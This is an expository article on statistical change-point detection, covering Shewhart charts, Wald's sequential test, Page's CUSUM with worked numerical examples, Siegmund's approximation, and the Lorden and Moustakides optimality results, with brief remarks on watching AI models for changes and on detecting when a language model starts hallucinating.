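# Change-point detection, from Page's CUSUM to Bayesian online methods, and its use on AI systems

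## How to notice that a stream of data has changed

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting whether and when the process behind a series of observations has changed. It began with factory inspection in the 1920s. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists power networks, internet traffic, epidemics and seismology among the field's current uses. Anyone who relies on an AI model run by somebody else faces the same problem, because they need to know whether the system answering today is the one that passed its tests last month.

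In the simplest version of the problem, observations X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on arrive one at a time. Up to some moment each comes independently from one distribution, with density f, and after that moment each comes from another, with density g. The moment of the switch is the change-point, and nobody announces it. If ν is the number of the last observation before the switch, the first n observations together have the density that Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, give:

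$$p_\nu(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{j=1}^{\nu} f(X_j)\times\prod_{j=\nu+1}^{n} g(X_j)$$

If ν is zero, the whole stream comes from g, and if ν is infinite, the change never happens. An analyst can usually estimate the baseline distribution f from old data. Assuming that g is also known is much stronger, since the analyst would have to know in advance what will go wrong.

A stream of twelve numbers makes this concrete:

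0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.6, 1.4, 0.7, 1.9, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6

The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for the first six values and rises after the sixth, so ν is 6. The first six values average −0.12 and the last six average 1.3. The shift is easy to see with all twelve values in view and the change point known, but harder to see as the values arrive one at a time. The seventh value, 1.4, looks a little high, but the old distribution produces a value at least that high about one time in twelve.

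Change-point detection can be done offline or online. Offline detection looks for changes in a finished series. For example, a hydrologist with a century of readings from the Nile might ask in which year the flow fell. Online detection checks after each new observation whether a change has happened, using only the data so far. Offline detection tends to locate a change more accurately because it can use data from both sides of it, but the answer may come too late to act on.

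A change-point requires the new behaviour to last, so a single surprising value is not necessarily one. If the seventh value had been 4.0 and the stream had then returned to hovering around zero, the 4.0 would have been an outlier, perhaps a sensor error, and the process would be the same as before. When a 4.0 arrives, it could be an outlier or the first observation of a new regime, and only further observations can distinguish the two.

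### Shewhart's control chart

Walter Shewhart, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, sketched the first systematic method in a memorandum of about one page in May 1924. He started from the fact that no factory makes identical units. His *Quality Control Charts* (1926) lists humidity, temperature, wear of machinery and the psychological condition of the workers among the causes of variation that a manufacturer may be unable to control. His *Quality Control* (1927) calls a product controlled if its deviations from the average are no larger than chance can explain. Larger deviations point to an "assignable" cause, one that an engineer can hope to find and remove.

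To make a Shewhart chart, an inspector plots each measurement in order and draws a centre line at the baseline mean, with limits three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits is an alarm. Shewhart chose three from experience with industrial processes, where it struck a reasonable balance between the cost of searching for nonexistent faults and the cost of missing real ones.

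For the twelve-number stream, the limits are −3 and 3. The largest value is 1.9, so the chart never signals a change, even with the warning lines that some inspectors add at two standard deviations.

The chart's weakness is that it judges each point alone. None of the last six values is unusual on its own, but the baseline distribution gives six consecutive values of 0.7 or more with a probability of only about 1 in 5,000. Choosing 0.7 after seeing the data makes the run look rarer than it is, but it would still be unusual after a large correction. Xie and colleagues describe the weakness as a loss of information, since the decision ignores all past observations. They also report that, among rules with the same rate of false alarms, the chart has the highest probability of catching a change at the observation where it occurs. That may be exactly what a factory wants for a large, sudden fault,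 but the chart is less suited to a small, lasting shift because it doesn't combine evidence across observations.

### False alarms and delay

A good detector raises few false alarms and detects changes quickly. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines a false alarm as a declaration of change before the change has occurred. The usual measure of false alarms is the mean time to false alarm, also called the average run length (ARL), which is the average number of observations until an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm.

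A detector could avoid all false alarms by never raising an alarm, or avoid any delay by raising one at the first observation. A threshold between these extremes sets the value at which the detector's statistic raises an alarm. Noise alone will sometimes push the statistic up, and a higher threshold makes the resulting false alarms rarer. But a real change then has to produce more evidence before it is detected, which takes more observations on a noisy stream.

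The tail areas of the normal distribution give exact figures for Shewhart's chart. The last two columns count the observations from the change up to and including the alarm.

| Limits, in standard deviations | Mean time to false alarm | Average wait after a shift of 1 standard deviation | Average wait after a shift of 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 81 | 15 | 1.4 |
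| 3 | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| 3.5 | 2,149 | 161 | 3.2 |

Most of the difficulty in change-point detection lies in catching small shifts. Tightening the limits from 3 to 2 shortens the wait for a small shift from 44 observations to about 6, but it also raises the false alarm rate from one every 370 observations to one every 22. The choice hardly matters for a large shift, since the chart catches it almost at once either way.

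Xie and colleagues show the same trade-off between false alarms and delay on a simulated stream whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, with noise of standard deviation 1. That shift is far too small to see in a plot of the data. Their detector, the cumulative sum that E. S. Page devised in the 1950s, adds up evidence over time. With a threshold of 2, it raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112, almost 400 observations before the change. A delay of 60 observations is two months for daily readings but one second for a sensor that reports sixty times a second. Statistics can describe the trade-off and identify the detector that offers the best one, but the choice of threshold should rest with the people who bear the consequences of false alarms and delays.

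Users of Shewhart's chart have long tried to improve it by looking at several points together. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, describes a version in which the inspector averages N observations at a time. The limits shrink in proportion to 1/√N because averages are less noisy than single values. On the twelve-number stream, with three-sigma limits, batches of two, three, four or five raise no alarm. Batches of six raise one at the twelfth observation, since the second batch averages 1.3 and the limit is 1.22, but only because the boundary between the batches happens to coincide with the change. A batch running from the fourth value to the ninth would have averaged 0.55, well below the limit.

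The other way is to add rules about runs of points. A common one stops production after seven consecutive points on the same side of the centre line, and the stream ends with six. According to SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL*, a software vendor's documentation page, adding a full set of eight such tests cuts the average wait to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 43.89 observations to about 9.7, while the mean time to false alarm falls from 370.4 to about 88.5. Tightening the limits to 2.5 instead gives nearly the same mean time to false alarm but a longer wait of 15 observations. Using past observations therefore helps, though the rules gain only some of the benefit, and by rather arbitrary means. A more principled method needs a way to weight each observation.

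### The log-likelihood ratio

Suppose a coin lands heads one time in three before the change and two times in three after it. A head is twice as probable after the change as before, so its likelihood ratio is 2. A tail is half as probable, so its ratio is ½. The ratios of independent flips multiply, so the sequence head, head, tail, head, head, head has a ratio of 2 × 2 × ½ × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. This means the sequence is 16 times as probable if all six flips came after the change as if they all came before it.

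Sums are easier to handle than products, so statisticians take logarithms. The log-likelihood ratio of an observation x is

$$\ell(x)=\log\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, each head adds 0.69 and each tail subtracts 0.69, and the six flips total 2.77. This quantity is useful for detecting changes because its average changes sign. Before the change, tails outnumber heads two to one, and a flip contributes −0.23 on average. After the change, the average is +0.23. For any two distributions that differ, the log-likelihood ratio is likewise negative on average before the change and positive after it. The average after the change is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence of g from f, and it measures how much evidence a typical new observation provides.

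For normally distributed data whose mean moves from μ₀ to μ₁ with standard deviation σ, *Change Detection Algorithms* gives the formula

$$\ell(x)=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(x-\frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right)$$

An observation counts in favour of the change when it lies closer to the new mean than to the old one. For an analyst who looks for a rise from 0 to 1 with unit noise, the formula shrinks to x − 0.5, and the twelve numbers become

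−0.2, −1.3, 0, −0.7, −0.4, −1.1, 0.9, 0.2, 1.4, 0.4, 0.8, 1.1

None of the first six is positive and all of the last six are. Real data are seldom this obliging.

The probability that a change has happened depends on both the likelihood ratio and the prior probability, which the analyst assigns before seeing the data. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the data equal the odds before the data times the likelihood ratio. Suppose somebody picks one of the two coins by a fair draw. The prior odds of the altered coin are 1:1, the six flips above raise them to 16:1, and the posterior probability is 16/17, or 94%. If only one coin in a hundred is altered, the same six flips raise the odds from 1:99 to 16:99, and the posterior probability is 14%. When changes are that rare, an alarm raised at a ratio of 16 will usually be wrong.

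The time of a change in a data stream is unknown, so a Bayesian analyst assigns a prior probability to each possible change-point. Polunchenko and colleagues describe the resulting rule. After each observation, the analyst computes the posterior probability that the change has already happened, and raises an alarm once it exceeds a threshold. Bayesian online change-point detection, a later method, tracks the probability of each possible run length, which is the time since the last change-point.

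### Wald's sequential test

We also need a rule for when to stop collecting evidence. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, replaced the fixed sample size of earlier tests with a choice after every observation to accept the hypothesis, reject it, or take another observation. In his sequential probability ratio test, the analyst keeps a running likelihood ratio and stops when it first leaves the interval between a low threshold A and a high threshold B. The analyst decides for g if the ratio leaves at the top and for f if it leaves at the bottom.

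The thresholds limit the probability of each error. Any sequence that ends the test at the upper threshold is at least B times as probable under g as under f. The total probability of all such sequences under f is therefore at most 1/B of their total probability under g, which cannot exceed 1. So the probability of wrongly deciding for g is at most 1/B. The same argument with f and g swapped shows that the probability of wrongly deciding for f is at most A. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions and takes only a few lines in *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes.

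The figures for the coin are exact because each flip doubles or halves the ratio, so the ratio lands on a threshold without jumping past it. With thresholds of 1/32 and 32, each kind of error has a probability of 1/33, or 3%, and the test takes 14 flips on average. A test that fixes the number of flips beforehand needs 23 to bring both errors below 5%. The sequential test saves flips by stopping early when a run of heads or tails is lopsided. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis, so a test can't be made faster under one by making it slower under the other. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) calls this "an extraordinary optimality property".

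Wald's test, however, assumes that one of two distributions produced all of the data, whereas in a changing stream each produced a part. Thresholds of −3 and 3 for the summed log-likelihood ratio keep each error rate to about 5%. For the first six of the twelve numbers, the running sum is −0.2, −1.5, −1.5, −2.2, −2.6, −3.7. The sum crosses the lower threshold at the sixth observation, so the test ends with the correct conclusion that the mean is 0, but the mean changes at the seventh.

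Wider thresholds do not help. With thresholds of −5 and 5, the test is still running when the mean rises, but the sum is at −3.7 by then, and the first five observations after the change only bring it back to 0. After the twelfth it is at 1.1, still far below 5. The longer the stream behaves normally, the further the sum falls, and the more evidence it then takes to detect a change.

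## Page's CUSUM

In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, adapted Wald's test to detect changes in a stream of data by resetting the running sum to zero whenever it would go negative. His method became known as the cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

Page published papers on both online and offline change-point detection in the journal *Biometrika*. "Continuous Inspection Schemes" (1954) introduced the CUSUM as an online method, with which an inspector decides after each new item whether to stop production. "A Test for a Change in a Parameter Occurring at an Unknown Point" (1955) takes a complete sample in its original order and tests offline whether a parameter changed within it. *Change Detection Algorithms* traces the offline problem to a third paper, from 1957, but the problem is already in the title of the 1955 paper.

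According to the 2024 review *The state of cumulative sum sequential changepoint testing 70 years after Page*, Page's 1954 decision rule was new because it used the full history of the process, whereas earlier rules used a fixed and usually small number of recent observations. The review describes Shewhart's chart as closer to a repeated search for outliers than to change-point detection.

### Restarting Wald's test

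Page proposed running Wald's test repeatedly. Whenever a test ends in favor of the baseline, the inspector discards the sum and starts a new test at zero with the next observation. The inspector raises the alarm the first time a test ends at the upper threshold.

We still have to choose the lower threshold. Suppose it is −2 for the twelve-number stream, whose log-likelihood ratios are x − 0.5. The first test ends at the fourth observation, where the sum is −2.2. The second test's sum is −1.5 when the mean rises, and only 3.3 by the twelfth observation. Page proposed a lower threshold of zero, so that no negative sum can build up. He argued for it on intuition, and other statisticians later proved that it is the best choice.

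With the lower threshold at zero, the whole procedure fits in one line. If ℓ(Xₜ) is the log-likelihood ratio of the observation at time t, the CUSUM is

$$S_t=\max\bigl(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ell(X_t)\bigr),\qquad S_0=0$$

and the alarm comes at the first t for which Sₜ is at least h, the threshold. The analyst has to store only one number between observations.

The table shows each step of the scheme on the twelve numbers, with a threshold of 4. The fourth column is the ordinary running sum from Wald's test, for comparison.

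| Observation | Value | Log-likelihood ratio | Running sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −3.7 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −2.8 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −2.6 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | −1.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 2.9 |
| 11 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.7 |
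| 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 |

The CUSUM rises above zero at the seventh observation, the first after the change, and passes 4 at the twelfth. Shewhart's chart never raises an alarm on these data.

An isolated 4.0 as the seventh value would have raised the CUSUM to 3.5, below its threshold, and the sum would then have fallen back toward zero by about 0.5 per observation. Shewhart's chart would have raised an alarm at once. The CUSUM is only partly protected against such outliers, though, since a single value of 4.5 is enough to take it from zero to its threshold.

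### The largest sum over all starting points

The same statistic can also be derived by estimating the unknown change-point directly. Suppose an analyst has t observations and wants to compare "the change came just before observation j" with "nothing has changed". Both hypotheses give the observations before j the same density, so those terms cancel, and the log-likelihood ratio is the sum of ℓ(Xᵢ) from i = j to i = t. Since j is unknown, the usual approach is to use its maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes this sum largest.

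For the twelve numbers, the sums ending at the twelfth observation are as follows.

| Starting observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum up to observation 12 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 | **4.8** | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The largest is 4.8, which is also the value of the CUSUM. The agreement holds for any stream:

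$$S_t=\max\Bigl(0,\;\max_{1\le j\le t}\;\sum_{i=j}^{t}\ell(X_i)\Bigr)$$

To see why, suppose that the formula holds at time t − 1. Every sum ending at time t consists of ℓ(Xₜ), either alone or added to a sum ending at t − 1. The earlier terms can add at most Sₜ₋₁, which is zero when no sum ending at t − 1 is positive. The largest sum ending at t is therefore Sₜ₋₁ + ℓ(Xₜ), and replacing a negative result by zero gives Page's recursion.

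The maximum can also be computed from the ordinary running sum. The sum from j to t is the running sum at t minus the running sum just before j, so it is largest when the subtracted value is the lowest so far. In the first table, the running sum ends at 1.1 and its lowest value is −3.7, so the maximum is 1.1 − (−3.7) = 4.8. *Change Detection Algorithms* describes this version as comparing the running sum with an adaptive threshold set h above its lowest value so far.

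In 1971, the mathematician Gary Lorden gave another interpretation of the CUSUM, in which a new test starts at every observation. The tests have no lower threshold, so none ever decides for the baseline, and each runs until its own sum reaches h. The CUSUM raises its alarm when the first of these sums reaches h. After a million observations, running the tests separately would mean updating a million sums. The recursion replaces those updates with one addition and a comparison with zero.

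In Page's paper, an inspector could give each item any score that was negative on average for good production and positive on average for bad, not only a log-likelihood ratio. The recursion still works with other scores, which is useful when the distributions are uncertain, but the result can no longer be interpreted as a likelihood ratio.

### Allowance and threshold

For normally distributed data, practitioners usually write the scheme in terms of two constants. Let z be the deviation of an observation from the baseline mean, measured in standard deviations, and let δ be the shift sought, in the same units. The log-likelihood ratio is then δ(z − δ/2). Dividing everything by δ, including the threshold, changes the scale of the sum but not the time of the alarm. What remains is

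$$S_t^{+}=\max\bigl(0,\;S_{t-1}^{+}+z_t-k\bigr),\qquad k=\frac{\delta}{2}$$

The constant k is called the allowance. An observation raises the sum only if it exceeds the baseline mean by more than k, so under ordinary noise the sum tends to fall back to zero. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5, which gives the formula already applied to the twelve numbers. For a shift of half a standard deviation, k is 0.25, and a threshold of 4 on the log-likelihood scale becomes h = 8.

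This version detects only increases. To catch decreases as well, Page ran a second sum alongside the first:

$$S_t^{-}=\max\bigl(0,\;S_{t-1}^{-}-z_t-k\bigr)$$

An alarm comes when either sum reaches h. On the twelve numbers the lower sum never exceeds 0.3.

The analyst rarely knows the size of the coming shift, so choosing k requires judgement. *Change Detection Algorithms* lists three options: the smallest shift that matters, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if undetected. The scheme is optimal only for the size chosen.

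SAS, a maker of statistical software, publishes tables for two-sided schemes that show how much a poor choice can delay detection. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, the mean time to false alarm is 368 observations, and with k = 1 and h = 2.5 it is a similar 358. The first scheme takes 29 observations on average to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, and the second takes 68. For a shift of two standard deviations, the first takes 5.2 and the second 3.3. A wrong guess therefore adds many more observations to the delay when the shift is smaller than expected than when it is larger. Lorden and Eisenberger suggested in 1973 running two CUSUMs at once, one tuned to small shifts and the other to large ones.

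### When the change happened

An alarm shows that a change has probably occurred, and the CUSUM also estimates when. It places the first observation from the new distribution just after the CUSUM was last at zero, because the sum starting there is the largest. In the example, the last zero is at observation 6, so the CUSUM correctly estimates that the new distribution began at observation 7.

The estimate can easily miss by a few observations. If the seventh value had been 0.4 instead of 1.4, the CUSUM would have stayed at zero for one more step, making the estimate one observation late. The estimate would have been one observation early if the sixth value had been 0.8, because the CUSUM would have risen above zero sooner. The difference between the alarm time and the estimated change-point matters when looking for a cause, because someone who starts at the alarm would search the wrong records.

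In the offline problem of Page's 1955 paper, the sample is complete, so the analyst can also estimate both means from the data. For each possible split into a first part of m observations and a second part of n, *Change Detection Algorithms* computes the product of m, n and the squared difference between the two averages. The split with the largest product is the best, and it also minimizes the total squared error around the two averages. On the twelve numbers, a split after the sixth gives 72, and the next best, after the eighth, gives 50. The method finds the right place without needing either mean in advance, but it returns a best split for any series, even one in which nothing changed, so a separate test is needed to establish that there was a change.

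Page's offline test soon had competitors. *Test Procedures for Possible Changes in Parameters of Statistical Distributions* (Kander and Zacks, 1966) cites earlier work by Chernoff and Zacks on a different statistic. For binomial data, such as counts of defective items, this statistic was more likely than Page's to detect a change for most positions and sizes of the shift.

### How long until an alarm

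To choose h, an analyst needs to know the mean time to false alarm and the average detection delay it produces. Page showed how to calculate both using Wald's theory. Each restart begins a cycle, which ends when the statistic either returns to zero and restarts or reaches h and triggers the alarm. If a cycle lasts N observations on average and ends at h with probability p, the mean time to an alarm is N/p.

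Under the baseline with k = 0.5, about 69% of cycles end at their first observation, because a value below 0.5 returns the sum to zero. Few of the others come close to the alarm threshold. As a result, the number of cycles before a false alarm varies widely, and a false alarm can come early even when the mean time to one is long. With a mean of 465 observations, the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 is roughly one in five.

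The exact values of N and p are solutions of integral equations that have to be solved numerically. Wald's approximations avoid this by assuming that a sum ends exactly on a threshold, but real sums overshoot. The CUSUM of the twelve numbers, for example, ended at 4.8 when the threshold was 4. Ignoring the overshoot is harmless for some purposes, but here it causes a large error. For a one-sided scheme with k = 0.5 and h = 4, Wald's approximations give a mean time to false alarm of 99 observations, less than a third of the true figure.

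David Siegmund, a statistician, worked out a correction in the 1980s. For normal data the average overshoot is about 0.583 standard deviations at each end of the test, and his approximation simply adds both amounts to the threshold. Basseville and Nikiforov, in *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, the book to which *Change Detection Algorithms* belongs, give a formula that, for observations measured in standard deviations, becomes

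$$\text{mean time to alarm}\approx\frac{e^{-2\Delta b}+2\Delta b-1}{2\Delta^2},\qquad b=h+1.166,\quad \Delta=\text{actual shift}-k$$

When the actual shift equals k, the formula reduces to b².

For h = 4, b is 5.166. If nothing has changed, Δ is −0.5 and the formula becomes (e^5.166 − 5.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 338 observations. After a shift of one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5, the exponential term is close to zero, and the result is about 8.3 observations. These results are close to the numerically computed values in the SAS tables.

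| Threshold h | Mean time to false alarm, Siegmund | Same, SAS | Average wait after a shift of 1 standard deviation, Siegmund | Same, SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 | 335.37 | 8.3 | 8.38 |
| 5 | 938 | 930.89 | 10.3 | 10.38 |

Siegmund's approximation is accurate enough to reveal a misprint in the SAS tables. For a one-sided scheme with k = 0.25 and h = 6, the tables list a mean time to false alarm of 350.80. The approximation gives 251, and doubling the corresponding two-sided entry, 125.40, gives 250.80.

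Raising h from 4 to 5 nearly triples the mean time to false alarm but adds only two observations to the wait for detection. When nothing has changed, the exponential term in the formula dominates, so the mean time to false alarm grows roughly in proportion to e^b. After the change, the sum climbs by about 0.5 per observation, so each extra unit of threshold adds two observations. The trade-off is much worse on Shewhart's chart, where widening the limits from 3 to 3.5 lengthens the mean time to false alarm about sixfold but adds 117 observations to the wait for the same shift.

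These waits assume that the CUSUM is at zero, its lowest possible value, when the change comes, which is the least favourable case. A scheme that has been running for a while will sometimes be above zero, which shortens the wait. The R help page for the function *xcusum.ad* reproduces figures that Crosier published in 1986 for this situation. For a two-sided scheme with k = 0.5 and h = 4, the average wait to detect a shift of one standard deviation was 7.68 observations, against 8.38 from zero.

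### Comparison with Shewhart's chart

A fair comparison needs the two-sided CUSUM, since Shewhart's chart watches both directions. Two sums produce more false alarms than one, and a simple rule covers the combination. At the moment when one sum first reaches the threshold, the other must be at zero, so it would still need its full average time from there. It follows that the rates of alarm add up:

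$$\frac{1}{L}=\frac{1}{L_{+}}+\frac{1}{L_{-}}$$

Here L is the mean time to an alarm for the pair, and L₊ and L₋ are the mean times for the separate sums. Before any change, L₊ and L₋ are equal, so the mean time to a false alarm is half what it would be with one sum. After an upward shift, the lower sum hardly ever reaches its threshold, so L is practically the same as L₊. SAS's *CUSUMARL Function* uses this rule for its two-sided figures.

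In the next table, the CUSUM columns come from SAS and all use k = 0.5, while the Shewhart column is calculated from the normal distribution. The first row gives the mean time to false alarm, and the other rows give the average wait for detection.

| Actual shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart, limits at 3 | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 168 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 74 | 139 |
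| 0.5 | 155 | 27 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

With h = 5 the CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than Shewhart's chart and still finds a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast. JMP, a statistics program that defaults to k = 0.5 and h = 5, publishes the same comparison in its user community, with matching figures. With h = 4 the CUSUM is even faster, but part of that speed comes from a lower threshold that raises more than twice as many false alarms as Shewhart's chart.

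Siegmund's formula gives the threshold at which the two-sided CUSUM has the same mean time to false alarm as Shewhart's chart, 370 observations. At that threshold, about 4.77, the CUSUM takes an average of 9.9 observations to detect a one-standard-deviation shift, compared with 44 for Shewhart's chart. SigmaXL's full set of run rules takes nearly the same time as the CUSUM but produces about four times as many false alarms.

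Shewhart's chart detects shifts of three standard deviations or more sooner than CUSUM does, but by less than one observation on average, so the difference matters only where a single bad item is expensive. An inspector concerned about both small and large shifts can run the two charts together and accept more false alarms. These figures assume that the baseline mean and standard deviation are known exactly, and errors in estimating either can change them considerably.

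### Barnard's V-mask

In 1959, before computers were common, the British statistician George Barnard described a version of the CUSUM that inspectors could apply to a plot by hand. The inspector plots the running sum of the deviations z without subtracting an allowance or resetting to zero. The slope is the current mean of z, so a shift appears as a bend. The inspector lays a V-shaped mask on its side over the plot, with its point h/k observations ahead of the latest value and its arms opening backwards. Each arm is a distance h from the centre line at the latest value, and k further away for each observation back. An alarm comes if any earlier point lies outside the arms. For the twelve numbers, the plotted sum rises from −0.7 at the sixth observation to 7.1 at the twelfth, a climb of 7.8. Six observations back, the lower arm is 4 + 6 × 0.5 = 7 below the latest value, so the sixth point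 lies outside by 0.8, the same margin by which the CUSUM exceeded its threshold. SAS notes that the mask is equivalent to two one-sided CUSUMs with the same h and k. It also warns against designing a mask from the error probabilities of Wald's test, as some textbooks do, because the mask has no region in which it accepts the baseline and the actual error rates may therefore be far from the intended ones.

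### Roberts's exponentially weighted average

S. W. Roberts, also in 1959, proposed averaging all past observations with weights that shrink steadily with age. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) follows the recursion

$$w_t=(1-\lambda)\,w_{t-1}+\lambda z_t,\qquad w_0=0$$

where λ is the weight of the newest observation. An alarm comes when wₜ moves too far from zero in either direction. With λ = 1 only the latest observation counts, which gives Shewhart's chart again, and smaller values make the average smoother and better at finding small shifts. With λ = 0.25 and limits at ±1.096, the mean time to false alarm is about 373 observations, close to that of a two-sided CUSUM with h = 4.77. On the twelve numbers the average stands at −0.15 when the mean rises and reaches 1.08 at the twelfth observation, just short of its limit. The CUSUM reaches 4.8 and just passes its own, so the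 two are practically level on this stream. They differ in how they treat the past. The EWMA discounts old observations at a fixed rate whatever they contain, and it can be on the wrong side of zero when a change arrives. The CUSUM gives equal weight to everything since its last zero, so the data determine how far back it reaches.

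## How fast a change can be detected for a given rate of false alarms

The CUSUM detects small shifts far sooner than Shewhart's chart and about as soon as Roberts's weighted average. In 1971 Lorden worked out how much any rule could improve on it. He first had to summarize the delay as a single number, since it varies with when the change comes and what the data looked like beforehand. Among rules with the same mean time to false alarm, none has the shortest average delay for every possible change-point, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky point out, so any ranking depends on how the delay is summarized.

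### Lorden's worst case

Lorden chose the most pessimistic summary. If T is the time of the alarm and ν the last observation before the change, his measure is

$$\sup_{\nu\ge 0}\;\operatorname{ess\,sup}\;\mathbb{E}_\nu\bigl[(T-\nu)^{+}\mid X_1,\dots,X_\nu\bigr]$$

The expectation averages the delay over the data that follow the change. The essential supremum is the largest value of this average over all histories X₁ to Xν, ignoring any set of histories with total probability zero. The outer supremum is the largest value of that result over all change-points.

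For the CUSUM, the worst history is any that leaves the sum at zero, so the waits from zero in the SAS tables are also Lorden's delays. Shewhart's chart has no memory, so its delay is the same after every history. Roberts's average has a longer delay under Lorden's measure than when it starts from zero, because past observations can leave it near the limit opposite the change. With λ = 0.25 and limits at ±1.096, the average may be at −1.09 when the mean rises by one standard deviation, and it then needs about three observations to get back to zero.

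### The logarithmic bound

How soon a detector can respond depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation after the change:

$$D(g\,\|\,f)=\int g(x)\,\log\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\,dx$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For normal data whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, it is δ²/2, which is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation and 0.005 for a shift of a tenth. The order of the two distributions matters. Each observation provides 0.81 nats on average if the standard deviation of the noise doubles but only 0.32 if it halves, so a halving is harder to detect.

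Lorden proved that among all rules whose mean time to false alarm is at least γ, the smallest achievable worst-case delay is

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{D(g\,\|\,f)}\,\bigl(1+o(1)\bigr)\qquad\text{as }\gamma\to\infty$$

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as γ grows. He also proved that the CUSUM achieves it.

The proof that the CUSUM does this well treats it as a series of tests, with a new one starting at every observation. Each test raises an alarm when its summed log-likelihood ratio reaches log γ. By Wald's argument, the probability that a given test ever does so under the baseline is at most 1/γ. Lorden showed that the mean time until any of the tests raises a false alarm is then at least γ. After a change, the test that starts with the first new observation gains D nats per step on average, so it needs about log γ / D steps. The CUSUM takes no longer than this test, because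 it raises an alarm as soon as any test does. Proving that no other rule does better required a harder argument.

Raising the CUSUM's threshold lengthens the time to a false alarm exponentially but the delay only linearly, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time to a false alarm, as it does in the bound. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds log 10 / D observations to the delay, which is 4.6 for a shift of one standard deviation. In Siegmund's approximation, lengthening the mean time to a false alarm from a thousand observations to a million raises the delay for that shift from 10.5 to 24.2, or about 4.6 for each tenfold increase. The added delay is longer when the divergence D is smaller, reaching 460 observations for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

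The divergence can also guide the choice of what to measure. In *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, Lubenia and Banerjee (2025) rank sensors by divergence for an observer who can use only one at a time. In one of their examples, the same event shifts the readings of a cheap sensor by 0.75 standard deviations and those of an expensive one by 1, so the divergences are 0.28 and 0.5. Their detector uses the expensive sensor while the evidence for a change is non-negative and switches to the cheap one when it falls below zero. Its worst-case delay is within a constant of the CUSUM's on the expensive sensor alone.

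### Why the formula is off at ordinary sizes

For a shift of one standard deviation and a mean time to false alarm of γ = 938 observations, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of log 938 / 0.5 = 13.7 observations, but the one-sided CUSUM with h = 5 takes about 10.3.

The bound is correct, but it holds in the limit and concerns only the ratio of the two numbers. For this shift, Siegmund's formula is close to 2e^b before the change and 2(b − 1) after it. Eliminating b gives

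$$\text{delay}\approx 2\log\gamma-3.4$$

Lorden's formula keeps the first term and drops the constant, which would subtract 3.4 observations. This overestimates the delay by a third at γ = 938 and by 14% at γ = 1,000,000, and the percentage error shrinks further as γ grows.

The constant arises mainly because the threshold used in the proof is higher than necessary. At h = log 938 = 6.84, the mean time to false alarm is about 6,000. Sums overshoot their threshold, so each test's probability of a false alarm is below the bound of 1/γ. Tests that start close together also share most of their data, so their false alarms come in clumps with long gaps between them.

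*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the formula log γ / D to the moment when a language model begins to make things up. With an estimated 3.5 nats of evidence per token (a word or piece of a word) and γ = 100, the formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens, which the paper presents as a limit that no detector can beat. For a delay this short, the terms that the formula neglects may be as large as the answer, and the estimate of 3.5 nats assumes normally distributed features. The result is better evidence that detection could take a few tokens instead of dozens than it is for a hard limit of 1.3.

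### Moustakides's theorem

Lorden's result left open whether some other rule might detect a change an observation or two sooner at a realistic γ. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, for every γ, no rule with a mean time to false alarm of at least γ has a smaller worst-case delay than the CUSUM whose threshold makes that mean time exactly γ.

The theorem requires independent observations and complete knowledge of both distributions. It does not cover a CUSUM tuned to the wrong shift or a two-sided scheme. With discrete data, adjusting the threshold may not be enough to achieve a chosen mean time to false alarm. For the coin that lands heads one time in three before the change and two times in three after it, the mean time can be 3, 12, 33, 78 or 171 flips, but nothing in between unless the analyst adds randomness to the rule.

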